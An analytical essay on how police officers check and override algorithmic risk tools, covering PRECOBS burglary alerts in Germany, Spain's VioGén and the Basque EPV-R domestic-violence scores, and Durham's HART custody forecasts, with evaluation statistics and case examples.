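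Even with perfect data, a later burglary would not prove that a rejection was wrong. Suppose an operator rejects an alert because the "burglar" was the victim's former husband, and two days later a stranger breaks into a flat three streets away. The rejection would be counted as an error, although the operator was right about the first case. Such coincidences are most likely in winter, when burglaries are most common.

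Gerstner notes that follow-up offences were no more common after rejected alerts than after accepted ones, even though nobody had ordered extra patrols for the rejected ones. He also warns against drawing any conclusion from Stuttgart's eight rejections.

### What operators checked

In July 2016 Gerstner's team interviewed the six operators from the two cities. All had worked on burglary before, for example as crime analysts. They understood the triggers well enough to predict, before a new case's data reached PRECOBS, whether it would set off an automatic alert. Some would have liked more training, and in the early weeks they often asked a colleague for a second opinion or went through the alerts in pairs.

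One limitation the operators described is that PRECOBS cannot recognise a break-in that arises from a personal relationship, such as one by a former partner. The record may look like a burglary by a stranger, but the offender has no reason to burgle the neighbours next. The operators did not regard this as a serious fault, because the system relied on their detective knowledge to catch such cases.

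Egbert and Leese spent three years researching predictive policing in Germany and Switzerland. Their book, *Criminal Futures* (2021), describes an officer rejecting a burglary alert. On a Monday morning in the summer of 2016, an officer in a Swiss police station loaded the weekend's burglaries into PRECOBS, which marked areas at higher risk over the next 72 hours. He checked the data behind each alert and dismissed one that looked like the result of relationship troubles. He accepted the rest and wrote a short memo for each, with a map and recommended measures.

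These officers could easily reject an alert because they knew the rules behind it, had information that the rules left out, had time to think, and made the final decision. The Baden-Württemberg operators said they did not feel the software was giving them orders.

The near-repeat areas were harder to judge. Operators could not always see why the developer had drawn them that way, and some seemed too large or included woodland. Knowing that a burglary arose from a divorce is a good reason to reject an alert, but a boundary that merely looks odd gives an operator little basis for a decision. Each area could also have only one automatic alert at a time. This was inconvenient in long, narrow areas, where the operator had to create a forecast by hand if a second burglary happened at the far end.

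Other errors came from bad data. Officers sometimes recorded a home burglary under the wrong section of the criminal code, so PRECOBS never received it. The operator could not correct the record and had to find the colleague responsible, which took time. Bavaria imported its data differently and did not have this problem. Records also often lacked information at first, but the operators said that they became more complete as the pilot went on.

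Operators may also have felt pressure to accept doubtful alerts, though nobody has tested whether this influenced them. If an operator rejects an alert and a burglary follows, anyone can find the mistake in the database, but if the operator accepts a pointless alert and nothing happens, the patrols may appear to have worked. PRECOBS counted a follow-up offence as a "success" because the forecast had come true, even though the program was meant to prevent burglaries.

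### What happened after the operator accepted

The operator's decision mattered because patrols mostly acted on it. Gerstner surveyed officers in the spring of 2016 and received 730 usable replies. In both cities, more than 90% of those who could judge said officers tried to follow the recommended measures as closely as possible. The sample was not representative, and people may overstate how closely they follow instructions, but the vehicle data also show that police presence usually rose.

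Police spent an average of about 48 hours on patrol work and other measures for each accepted alert. Some patrol officers called the operators to complain, and according to the operators, explaining the alert usually satisfied them. Among survey respondents who expressed a view, 59% in Stuttgart opposed keeping the software, while 62% in Karlsruhe wanted to keep it. Stuttgart had far more alerts, most of them created by its own operators, and officers there reported more staff shortages as a result. Because adding an alert creates work for other people, the power to add alerts needs at least as much scrutiny as the power to reject them.

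### The second pilot

Baden-Württemberg stopped using PRECOBS when its licence ran out in December 2016, partly because the evaluation had produced no clear result. In October 2017 the state's data protection commissioner criticised the software in a press release, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Big Data bei der Polizei?* (2017), saying the evaluation had found hardly any positive effects. By then the police had started a second pilot in the same two districts.

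Gerstner and Dohse (2023) evaluated this pilot, which ran from August 2017 to June 2018, in a report also titled *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*. Operators rejected 35 of 308 alerts, or 11%, almost exactly the same share as before. The rate was again about 7% in Stuttgart but rose to 25% in Karlsruhe.

The overall rate is even less informative this time, because operators had created about three-quarters of the accepted alerts themselves, and only 64 were automatic. If all 35 rejected alerts were automatic, operators would have rejected 35 of 99 automatic alerts, or 35%. The true figure is probably lower, but it could be well above 11%.

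The second pilot included a randomised experiment from late October 2017 to early April 2018. After an operator accepted an alert, police used a random number generator to decide whether to send it to patrols. They sent 95 alerts and kept 76 silent, leaving local officers to respond as they normally would. The experiment tested whether sending accepted alerts helped, but it could not show whether operators were right to reject others, because the draw excluded rejected alerts. A fairer test of the rejections would compare them with the silent alerts, since neither led to organised extra patrols.

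The silent alerts are a better test of the operators' own forecasts. Another burglary occurred in the circle after 6 of the 18 silent automatic alerts that operators had approved (33%), compared with 9 of the 56 silent forecasts that operators had made from scratch (16%). These numbers are small. The operators also made most of their forecasts in the fringe, outside the areas that the developer had chosen because near repeats were common there, so the lower rate doesn't show that they had poor judgment.

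Comparing alerts that were sent out with silent ones showed a similar pattern. Among automatic alerts, 18% of those sent out had a follow-up offence in the circle, compared with 33% of silent ones. Among operator forecasts the reverse was true, with 27% for those sent out and 16% for silent ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. After adjusting for police presence and the distances to the nearest major road and the near-repeat area, Gerstner and Dohse estimated that sending an alert prevented about 0.3 follow-up offences on average. The estimate for automatic alerts alone was about 0.5, but that is based on only 40 cases.

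These estimates give a rough idea of how much the 19 rejections of machine-generated alerts recorded in the first evaluation mattered. If those alerts had been typical, sending them out would have prevented between five and ten burglaries and taken about 840 hours of police work. But the operators rejected them because they did not think they were typical. If the operators were right, the patrols would have prevented few burglaries or none, and the rejections saved most of those hours.

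Operators could also override the experiment's random draw and send officers if they saw an unusual cluster of burglaries, provided they documented the decision. They did so five times. In three other cases, patrol officers asked why a burglary had not led to an alert, when the draw had assigned it to the silent group. One operator suspected that patrol officers had begun to "think in triggers" themselves.

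The operators said patrol officers were more willing to follow an instruction when it was backed by a PRECOBS alert. Before the software, Stuttgart's analysts often had to argue for why a street needed a patrol, and they found that the word "alarm" motivated people better than a remark that a place was busy. This is only the operators' impression, but most of the alerts were human forecasts, so patrol officers who trust them because they seem to come from a computer may give a colleague's hunch too much weight.

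### PRECOBS after 2018

The second evaluation covered the period up to June 2018 and largely confirmed the first. Gerstner's *Predictive Policing* (2019), a short summary for the institute, concluded that the software could forecast burglary risk to some extent but had only moderate preventive effects. The two senior detectives whom Gerstner and Dohse interviewed still valued PRECOBS, although both brought up its cost. One of the Stuttgart side's main arguments for the program was that it could produce an overview of burglaries in minutes rather than hours, a benefit that had little to do with forecasting.

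Home burglaries, the problem PRECOBS was bought to solve, also fell by 30% in Germany, from 167,136 recorded in 2015 to 116,540 in 2017. They fell in states with different forecasting tools and in other European countries too, so the decline can't be credited to PRECOBS. With fewer burglaries, the software produced fewer automatic alerts for operators to check.

Gerstner and Dohse's report describes PRECOBS as still in use elsewhere, in parts of Bavaria and some Swiss cantons. The report appeared in 2023 but cites web pages last checked in 2020, so this description may have been several years old when it was published. A newer version, PRECOBS Enterprise, was in use or on trial in Bavaria, Saxony and several Swiss cantons. Baden-Württemberg had access to it but did not use it in the pilot stations. Other German states built their own tools, including Berlin's KrimPro.

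Egbert and Leese describe a Swiss officer checking alerts one morning, so the operator's check was not unique to Baden-Württemberg. One morning is too little to tell how often Swiss operators rejected alerts, and the counts from Stuttgart and Karlsruhe may not apply there, partly because Swiss forces could receive better data. In Zurich, officers recorded burglaries on tablet computers and sent them over the mobile network, so PRECOBS had the details sooner and an operator would have had less reason to wait.

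## Overrides of domestic abuse risk scores

Spanish police use software called VioGén to assign a risk level to each woman who reports violence by a current or former partner. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, whereas operators in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe could stop a burglary alert they thought was weak. VioGén has run since July 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 it had produced more than 7.1 million risk assessments, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the interior ministry order that contains the current rules.

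### From the interview to a risk level

When a woman reports an attack, an officer interviews her and fills in a form called the VPR. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), an interior ministry manual for officers, describes a version with 35 indicators. Six concern the history of violence in the relationship, and 17 concern the man, including any jealousy, addiction or threats of suicide. The rest cover the woman's vulnerability, any children, and aggravating circumstances, including whether she thinks he could kill her. For some indicators, the officer also records how serious the behaviour was.

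The manual tells officers to let the woman tell her story and then check it against witnesses, medical reports and other sources, rather than read the form out as a list of questions. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes an officer going through the online form with the woman and ticking each item.

VioGén gives each answer a preset weight and adds the weights to determine the risk level, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, a Spanish group that examines algorithms. To use invented numbers, if the use of a weapon counted for four points and job loss for one, a man who had threatened his wife with a knife and recently lost his job would add five points to her score. The ministry has not published the real weights. *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de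 género* (San Martín Segura, 2023) explains that the program does not learn from new cases and that the same answers always produce the same level.

Since March 2019, VioGén has also run a second calculation, the H-scale, which estimates the risk that the man will kill. The H-scale can automatically raise a risk level that the first calculation set at medium or below. The software therefore makes some of the upward corrections that would otherwise depend on an officer.

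Until 2025 there were five risk levels: *no apreciado* (usually translated as "negligible"), low, medium, high and extreme. Each had its own police measures, according to statistics on the system from Spain's equality ministry, the Ministerio de Igualdad. A 2024 New York Times investigation of VioGén, republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, found that women with lower scores mainly received follow-up calls, while higher scores led to patrols and tracking of the man's movements. At the extreme level, police provided 24-hour surveillance.

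Judges see the result too, because it goes into the police report. In a 2016 case near Seville, a judge refused a woman a restraining order, citing her negligible score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later. An officer who leaves a wrong score in place may therefore mislead judges who did not see the interview.

### How an officer changes the level

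Once the form is complete and VioGén has displayed a risk level, the officer may choose a higher one. The Ministerio del Interior requires the officer to consider the change necessary to better protect the woman and to base it on signs that the form's indicators do not reflect. Read literally, the second condition lets officers raise the level when they learn something the form leaves out, but not because they think the formula gives too little weight to strangulation, which the form already covers.

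Neither of the clauses that allow a higher level requires the officer to write down a reason, though officers may add observations. Eticas recommended that officers include a justification with every score, which would at least let a reviewer see what the officer knew. But when police stop monitoring a case for an exceptional reason, such as the man's imprisonment, the officer must record the specific cause and inform the judge and prosecutor.

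Officers can also influence a woman's protection without recording an override. They may complete the first form as many times as necessary within 72 hours, before the police report goes to court, and only the last version counts. If a neighbour's statement changes two answers and raises the level, the officer has corrected the recommendation, but the records show only that the officer accepted the final score. An officer could also adjust a borderline answer to reach the level they wanted. The manual encourages some caution here, telling officers who hesitate between two degrees of severity to mark the more serious one. Officers may also add protective measures beyond those the level requires, without changing the level.

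Officers cannot lower a level, but VioGén may do so if the answers have improved when police reassess an active case. These periodic reassessments use another form, the VPER, which includes favourable signs, such as the man having kept his distance or joined a support programme. Officers may also deactivate a low-risk case, which ends direct police monitoring, if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. Deactivation reduces the woman's protection on the basis of an officer's judgement, although her recorded level stays the same.

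VioGén also checks officers' answers for consistency. If an officer marks certain indicators as present in a first assessment and omits them from another assessment after a new incident within four months, the software displays a warning. The officer then decides which answer is right.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Almost every discussion of VioGén includes the claim that officers keep the automatic risk level in 95% of cases. The claim has appeared in at least three places, none of which includes the number of assessments counted.

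In 2020, AlgorithmWatch attributed the 95% figure to an unnamed 2014 study. This may be J. Zurita Bayona's doctoral thesis, completed in 2014 at the Autonomous University of Madrid. San Martín Segura cites the thesis for an empirical study of how police had applied the forms up to December 2013, but does not mention the 95%, so the connection is only a guess.

Eticas repeated the 95% figure in its audit, which it began in 2021 with the Ana Bella Foundation, a group that supports abused women. The ministry had not acted on its offers of a free internal audit, so Eticas reverse engineered the system from outside. Eticas does not explain in its summary how it arrived at 95%, and it may have taken the number from earlier work. In 2024 Spanish officials told The New York Times that police accepted the scores about 95% of the time, but they also did not specify a sample or a period.

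The override rate is 5% in both the 2014 study and the officials' 2024 statement, which is suspicious because the ministry replaced the form and added the H-scale in between. According to the VioGén psychologist Juan José López Ossorio, the number of high-risk cases almost doubled under the new procedure. If the software now raises many risk levels by itself, officers would presumably raise fewer. The rate may have stayed the same by coincidence, but the officials may also have been quoting a ten-year-old figure.

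Whether the 95% refers to women or to assessments also matters, because police had carried out an average of between eight and nine assessments per woman by January 2025. If officers raised the risk level in 5% of assessments, and never more than once for the same woman, just over 40% of the women would have had their level raised. The share would be far smaller if the overrides were concentrated on a few difficult cases.

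Officers could raise a risk level but not lower it, so the acceptance rate includes cases where the officer thought the level was too high. It also includes every case already at the extreme level, which officers couldn't raise any further. The rate therefore can't show whether oversight works. None of the three reports covers the revised system, VioGén 2, which came into force in June 2025.

### Repeat violence after a low score

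According to interior ministry figures, about 8% of women whom the algorithm placed at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, later reported further harm. These cases count as false negatives, although a "low" score does not rule out harm.

Repeat harm was at least more common at the higher of the two risk levels. But it is hard for an officer to identify which low-risk women will be harmed again. About 140 of every 1,000 women at low risk reported further harm, so an officer who raised low scores at random would pick one of them about one time in seven. Overrides improve on the score only if officers do better than that. The ministry's figures do not show whether they do, because they do not separate the women whose level an officer raised from those whose level stayed the same.

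The true rates of harm are probably higher, because some women do not report a second attack. Others don't tell police everything the first time. A woman from a village in southern Spain, whom The New York Times calls Luz, repeatedly received low scores because she was afraid and ashamed to answer officers fully, some of whom she knew. Her level rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer and police got better information. Without that information, even an attentive officer with the power to override her scores might not have been able to correct them.

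### Women killed after a negligible or low score

Current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and the Times investigation. Police had assessed 247 of them with VioGén. The others had never come to police attention, so no officer could have raised their scores.

The ministry declined to disclose the scores of the 247 women. The newspaper instead reviewed reports that a judicial agency had published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. They gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom had been scored as negligible or low risk. That is strong evidence that VioGén missed danger, or that police entered answers that concealed it.

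The scores may still have been informative. In 2024, 83% of VioGén's active cases were at levels that indicated little risk. If the scores had been unrelated to who was killed, about 81 of the 98 women would have been at those levels, rather than 55. This comparison is rough because the deaths and the active cases come from different years. But a score can be informative and still fail to flag most victims when the low-risk group is so large that even a small risk within it leads to many deaths.

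The judicial figures don't show how many of the 55 deaths an override could have prevented. One reason is that an officer needed grounds to raise the level. Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with part of a wooden shoe rack in January 2022, and police accepted a low score and sent her home without further protection. Seven weeks later he killed her. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble, told the newspaper that police had not interviewed them, so the officer could hardly have used their evidence to override the score.

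An override could have prevented a killing only if the higher risk level also made a difference. The remaining 43 of the 98 women did not have negligible or low scores, and their partners still killed them. The ministry adds that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner from the one police had assessed. In those cases, an override on the day of the interview might have lapsed before the killing or applied to a different man.

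Other overrides would have been unnecessary. About three in 10,000 of the women who reported violence were later killed. Officers who raised risk levels at random would have to raise more than 3,000 to include one woman whom a partner later killed. Officers may do much better than chance, particularly when they have heard the woman's account in person, but the deaths alone aren't enough to measure how much better.

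A negligible score on file may come from an officer rather than the algorithm. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 court ruling that held the interior ministry responsible for the Civil Guard's poor protection of a woman who had reported her husband. VioGén had rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded it as negligible without further inquiries. This appears to be the 2016 case near Seville, in which the woman's family won a verdict against the state in 2020, although the newspaper attributes the negligible rating to VioGén. If it is the same case, the officers overrode the algorithm and made its error worse.

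Eticas also counted 71 women murdered between 2003 and 2021 who had earlier filed a report but had not been given a risk level that brought police protection. That period begins four years before VioGén existed, so the figure cannot measure the software's failures alone.

Counts of murdered women also leave out murdered children. In 2018 a psychologist in Castellón, whom AlgorithmWatch calls Itziar P., gave police recordings of her husband threatening that they would "all end up dead". VioGén rated the risk as low, and a judge relied partly on that rating in refusing to stop the husband's visits. Seven months later the husband killed the couple's two daughters. The following year's revision of VioGén added a warning for children at risk. This correction to the tool followed deaths, as did the H-scale, which originated in a national study of domestic homicides.

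### What VioGén 2 changed

VioGén 2 removed the negligible risk level on 30 June 2025, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The Ministerio del Interior says the old label seemed to contradict later events in some cases, when women whose risk police had "not appreciated" were seriously attacked. The new low level has two subdivisions. Police must reassess a woman within 60 days if court measures are in force, and within 90 days if they are not.

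The change also affects when police can deactivate a case. Eticas found that 45% of cases were rated negligible risk. Under the 2020 manual, police could generally deactivate such a case without contacting the woman again, if no court measures were in force and the circumstances did not make it inadvisable. To deactivate a low-risk case under VioGén 2, police must have contacted her at least once, preferably in person, and reassessed her risk after the first court decision. These requirements give an officer another chance to notice that the first score was wrong.

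The new rules leave officers' power over the risk level unchanged. They state that the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with VioGén, but the detailed clauses still allow officers only to raise the level. For later assessments, the rules add that officers may consider information entered in the system by other institutions, such as prisons or social services. This could help an officer who would otherwise have only the woman's account and the police files.

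Future override rates will be hard to compare with the old 5%. Under the old system, an officer who raised a woman's risk score from negligible to low was making an override. Under VioGén 2 her score starts at low, so there is no override to record. The override rate could therefore fall even if officers are just as willing to disagree with the score as before.

### The Basque tool and two Australian ones

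The Basque police, the Ertzaintza, use a separate questionnaire called the EPV-R. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, it has 20 items worth up to 48 points in total. A score above 10 means medium risk, above 18 high risk and above 24 severe risk. Officers must complete at least 12 items, including six of the most predictive ones.

Officers use much of their discretion before the score is calculated. They rate how jealous the man is, from zero to three, and decide whether either partner comes from a culture "other than the Western one", with no list of countries to consult. Two officers could therefore reach different scores for the same couple without either of them overriding anything.

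Ertzaintza officers, like police in the rest of Spain, may raise the score but not lower it. Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector who developed the force's domestic violence platform, said that "we normally increase the grading". He may have meant that officers raise most scores, whereas officers elsewhere in Spain accept 95% of them. He may also have meant only that any change officers make is an increase, which the rules guarantee. Nobody can check, because the Ertzaintza does not record how often officers change the score.

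Good records would be valuable because the EPV-R seems to need correction. In a preliminary study from 2022, the tool classified 53% of severe cases as non-severe when the cut-off was 10 points. Julián García, who co-wrote the study, was an examining judge for 14 years and recalls a man who watched his partner from a bench outside her home and rang her bell at night. The man's EPV-R score was low, perhaps because the tool gives a lot of weight to weapons and physical violence. García judged the risk high and granted a protection order. If officers regularly raised scores in such cases, they may have been making up for a serious defect in the tool, but the police have no figures to show whether they did.

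Fernandez points out that nobody has killed a woman under Ertzaintza protection since 2011. This is an encouraging sign for the protection but little evidence that the scores are accurate, because a woman whose risk the tool underrates may never receive protection. Men killed 20 women in the region between 2011 and 2020, and the official statistics do not show whether any of the women had protection.

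Two Australian tools also allow professional overrides: the VP-SAFvR, which police in Victoria use to screen family violence reports, and the DVSAT, a safety assessment used in New South Wales. A force that records overrides can take women with the same score and compare those whose risk level officers raised with those whose level they left unchanged. If the upgraded women suffer more repeat violence, the officers probably noticed something that the checklist didn't capture. If the two groups fare equally, the result is harder to interpret, because the upgraded women may have been in more danger but received extra protection that prevented attacks. Spain's published figures don't allow this comparison.

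### Why officers rarely raise the level

The simplest explanation is that the score is usually good enough. AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2017 study by López Ossorio and his team measured VioGén's accuracy by the "area under the curve" and got values between 0.658 and 0.8. The area under the curve is the probability that a woman who is attacked again had a higher score than one who isn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. VioGén is clearly better than chance, but it puts between a fifth and a third of such pairs in the wrong order, so officers have plenty of mistakes to find, if they can recognise them. The study was also done by people who helped to build VioGén, and Eticas complains that this is true of most research on the system.

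A better version of this explanation starts from the design of the first form. San Martín Segura notes that its makers tuned it to miss as few dangerous cases as possible, even though this meant overrating some others. When a tool already tends to overrate risk and officers can only raise its scores, even an attentive officer will have fewer reasons to override it. An equally accurate system that let officers lower scores might have a much higher override rate.

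Fear of blame is not an entirely convincing explanation for why officers leave risk scores unchanged, because it should make them raise scores often. An officer who leaves a woman at low risk will face questions if she is attacked, but if the officer raises her level and nothing happens, nobody can show that this was a mistake. Fear would discourage overrides only if officers believed that following the software protected them, and some critics think they do. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote an EU report on VioGén and other police efforts, told the Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". The Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo describes the opposite problem, saying that people credit the system for successes and blame humans for failures. Neither offers figures on how officers behave under this pressure.

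The evidence on training is stronger, though still indirect. Officers need to be able to recognise danger themselves before they can say that a score has missed it. According to the 2020 manual, assessors need more specialised knowledge when their own judgement plays a larger part in the result. In 2017 the Civil Guard had 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children, fewer than one per station. *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* (Morondo Taramundi, 2025) cites Council of Europe monitors who found that training on gender violence for Spanish police and legal staff was insufficient and mostly optional. The 2025 rules make training compulsory for staff with access to VioGén's data and require them to renew it periodically. Depending on what the forces put in the courses, officers may learn when to distrust a score, or mainly how to handle the form and the data.

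Workload is probably the most underrated explanation. Every override creates more work, because a higher level brings compulsory protective measures and more frequent reassessments. A police union said in 2024 that in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 women. If an officer had exactly 100 cases, all at the same level, the intervals in VioGén 2 would require at least the following number of routine reassessments a day.

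| Risk level | Longest interval between reassessments | Reassessments a day for 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Low, no court measures | 90 days | 1.1 |
| Low, court measures in force | 60 days | 1.7 |
| Medium | 30 days | 3.3 |
| High | 7 days | 14 |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 33 |

Raising one woman's risk level from low to medium doubles or triples the number of times police must reassess her, not counting any patrols. The officer who conducts the first interview may not have to do this work, because specialist staff often take over the case and other units may provide the protection. But officers know that their colleagues are busy, and the rules provide for shortages. Officers who cannot provide all the compulsory measures in a case must tell those who control the staff and equipment, and record the problem in VioGén.

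A heavy workload also makes it harder to find the evidence that would justify an override. The Civil Guard commander in Seville said about 20 new cases arrived every day, each requiring an investigation. An officer with that many cases may have time to complete the form but not to call a neighbour or visit a school. The ministry could test how much this matters by publishing override rates for units with light and heavy caseloads, and for specialist and ordinary officers.

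## Setting the officer's own forecast beside the algorithm's

Spanish officers see VioGén's risk level before they decide whether to raise it, so nobody can tell what they would have concluded without it. Custody officers at Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, decide what happens to suspects after arrest. In September 2016 they began to record their own forecast of each suspect's behaviour, while the force's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) produced another. After two years, arrest records would show which forecasts had come true.

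### How 509 trees vote

The Cambridge criminologist Geoffrey Barnes built HART with the force, using about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. The fullest account is *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016), a master's thesis that Barnes supervised. Sheena Urwin was Durham's head of criminal justice, so she and Barnes were both insiders.

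HART is a "random forest" of 509 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions. One tree might start with whether the suspect is under 25, go on to how long ago the last arrest was, and end in a forecast. Each tree comes from a random selection of past cases and of HART's 34 predictors, so the trees differ. Every tree casts one vote, and the risk level with the most votes becomes the forecast:

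- High: a new serious offence within two years, such as murder, grievous bodily harm, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence.
- Moderate: new offences within two years, but no serious ones.
- Low: no new offence within two years.

According to *Written evidence (NTL0037)*, which the British privacy group Big Brother Watch submitted to Parliament, 29 of the predictors concern the suspect's criminal history. The others include age, gender, two postcode measures and the number of police intelligence reports about the person. HART counts those reports regardless of their reliability.

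The vote can be very close. In one case that Urwin describes, 198 trees voted low, 196 moderate and 115 high. The forecast was therefore low, even though 61% of the trees had predicted some offending. An officer who saw only the word "low" could not tell this suspect apart from one for whom 454 trees had voted low.

HART's "offences" are arrests, which may not lead to convictions. Urwin examined three suspects whom HART would have rated low risk and whom police then arrested for something serious. None of those arrests led to a conviction. Police had arrested the first suspect for arson and grievous bodily harm, and a court acquitted that suspect.

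### The error Durham most wanted to avoid

Developers can tune a random forest to make fewer errors of one kind if they accept more of another. Durham most wanted to avoid giving a low rating to someone who then committed a serious offence, so HART leans towards higher ratings.

Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which Barnes had used to build it. She compared what HART would have forecast with the arrests over the following two years. HART was right in 62.8% of cases, down from the 68.5% estimated with the original data. Rating everyone moderate risk would have been right in 48% of cases.

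Only 2.4% of the suspects HART rated low were later arrested for a serious offence, so the University of Cambridge's account of the project calls the system "98% accurate" at avoiding the most dangerous error. That figure covers only the suspects rated low. About 1,765 custody events in 2013 preceded an arrest for a serious offence, and HART rated 931 of them high (53%), about 726 moderate and 108 low. Two-thirds of its high forecasts were wrong.

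Whether those errors were acceptable depends on what the forecast was for. The Cambridge account opens with an officer deciding whether to release a man on bail. But Urwin told a House of Commons committee in December 2017 that, despite the talk of bail and custody, HART was meant to support decisions about rehabilitation. A moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, Durham's alternative to prosecution, which deferred the case while the suspect worked on the causes of their offending.

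HART's tuning does not fit that purpose very well. The 726 suspects it wrongly rated moderate would have met Checkpoint's risk test, but they were later arrested for a serious offence. And 54% of its high forecasts were for people later arrested only for less serious offences, the group Checkpoint was meant to help. Durham had guarded most carefully against wrong "low" ratings, which would matter more in deciding whom to release.

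### What officers forecast on their own

From 20 September to 9 November 2016, custody officers predicted, yes or no, whether police would arrest each suspect for a new offence in the Durham area within two years, and whether any of the offences would be serious. A suspect counted as high risk if the officer predicted an arrest for a serious offence, moderate risk if the officer predicted an arrest but no serious offence, and low risk if the officer predicted no arrest.

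HART also made a forecast each time, but officers could not see it, and they still could not when Urwin finished her thesis that December. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* describes a later plan to let officers see the forecast in randomly selected cases. That experiment would have tested whether seeing the forecast affected what officers did, which cannot be learned by comparing officers' forecasts with ones hidden from them.

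Urwin had 888 custody events with both forecasts. Converting her percentages back into cases gives the following table.

| | Officer: high | Officer: moderate | Officer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HART: high | 14 | 102 | 18 | 134 |
| HART: moderate | 31 | 354 | 118 | 503 |
| HART: low | 12 | 108 | 131 | 251 |
| Total | 57 | 564 | 267 | 888 |

Officers' forecasts matched HART's in 499 cases, or 56%. Oswald and colleagues later reported almost the same figure, 55.5%. The forecasts differed most on which suspects were high risk. HART rated 134 suspects (15%) high, while officers rated only 57 (6%) high. Both gave a high rating in only 14 cases, or 10% of HART's high forecasts. Of the other 43 suspects whom officers rated high, HART rated 12 low.

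Officers gave a lower rating than HART in 238 cases and a higher one in 151. Under VioGén's rule, which lets officers raise a rating but not lower it, they could not have acted on their lower ratings, and those 238 cases would have been recorded as acceptances.

Durham officers' forecasts differed from the algorithm's in 44% of cases, whereas Spanish officers reportedly change about 5% of VioGén's scores. The Durham officers had not seen the algorithm's forecast, so the 44% is not an override rate, and some officers might have deferred to the algorithm if they had seen its forecast. People may well disagree less once they have seen a machine's answer, but the two systems and the rules around them are too different for this comparison to prove it.

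### How much of the agreement was chance

Much of the 56% agreement between officers and HART could have arisen by chance. Officers rated 63.5% of suspects moderate, and HART rated 56.6% moderate. If the two sets of forecasts were unrelated, both would be "moderate" in about 36% of cases (0.635 × 0.566), both "low" in 8.5% and both "high" in 1%, for a total agreement of about 45%.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

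kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Durham, kappa is (0.562 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454), or about 0.20. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so officers and HART were about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Giving half credit to forecasts one level apart, because high versus moderate is a smaller disagreement than high versus low, raises kappa only to 0.23.

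A low kappa does not show that the officers or the model forecast badly. Officers with information the model lacks should sometimes disagree with it, and high agreement could come from a shared bias.

### Why officers seldom said "high"

Urwin suggests that officers chose "moderate" because they feared a serious mistake in either direction. Oswald and colleagues also write that officers avoided both extremes. The 888 forecasts support this only for "high", since officers chose "low" in 30% of cases, slightly more often than HART.

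The wording of the questions may explain much of the remaining disagreement between officers and HART. Officers had to say whether they thought the suspect would commit a serious offence. Even among suspects whom HART rated high in the 2013 test, only about one in three was later arrested for a serious offence. An officer who put the chance at one in three should have answered no, while HART could rate the same suspect high because Durham had chosen to tolerate false alarms. The two ratings could therefore differ even if the officer's estimate of the risk matched the model's. Asking officers for a percentage would have avoided this problem.

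It doesn't explain the 43 suspects whom officers rated high and HART did not. Officers may have had information about these people that HART lacked, because the model used only Durham's own records. Urwin examined nine cases from 2013 in detail, and in five of them the Police National Computer held a warning about the suspect, such as one for violence or mental health problems. Such warnings can also mislead. One of the five suspects, whom HART had rated high, was not arrested again in the next two years.

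### Who was right more often

Barnes later followed up suspects brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. Thompson (2022) reported his preliminary results in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, an article for the trade magazine Police Professional. HART's forecasts were right in 53.8% of cases and the officers' in 52.2%.

HART made 16 more correct forecasts per 1,000 than the officers did. Thompson does not give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate whether the difference could be due to chance. Barnes called HART "noticeably better" than the officers, which overstates the overall difference.

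Neither the officers nor HART predicted very accurately. HART's accuracy was nine percentage points lower than in the 2013 test, perhaps because a model built on cases from 2008 to 2012 had become outdated. If the mix of outcomes was still roughly what it had been in 2013, both the officers and HART did only a little better than someone would have by rating every suspect moderate risk.

A near tie was still a good result for the officers by the standards of earlier research. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 31 studies in which risk assessment tools were generally more accurate than unaided judgement. Urwin cites an older review of 136 studies in which human judges clearly outperformed the statistical method in only eight, usually because they had more information. Durham's officers also had more information than the model, and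 may have needed it to do about as well as even an ageing one.

The results by risk group are harder to interpret. Of the suspects HART rated low risk, 78.8% were not arrested again, compared with 66.5% of those the officers rated low risk. The HART figure is believable because it is close to the 78.6% found in the 2013 test.

HART's better "low" forecasts could account for its whole lead. If officers and HART each used "low" as often as they did in the 888 cases, these forecasts would have given HART about 23 more correct answers per 1,000 than officers, which exceeds its overall lead of 16. Officers would then have been slightly better than HART on everyone else.

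The figures for high risk can't be right as reported. According to Thompson, 89.8% of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence had been rated high by HART, and 81.2% by officers. But officers rated only 6% of suspects high in the 888 cases, and about 12% of the 2013 suspects went on to a serious arrest. With those proportions, officers could have identified little more than half of the dangerous suspects even if all their high forecasts were correct. HART identified only 53% in the 2013 test.

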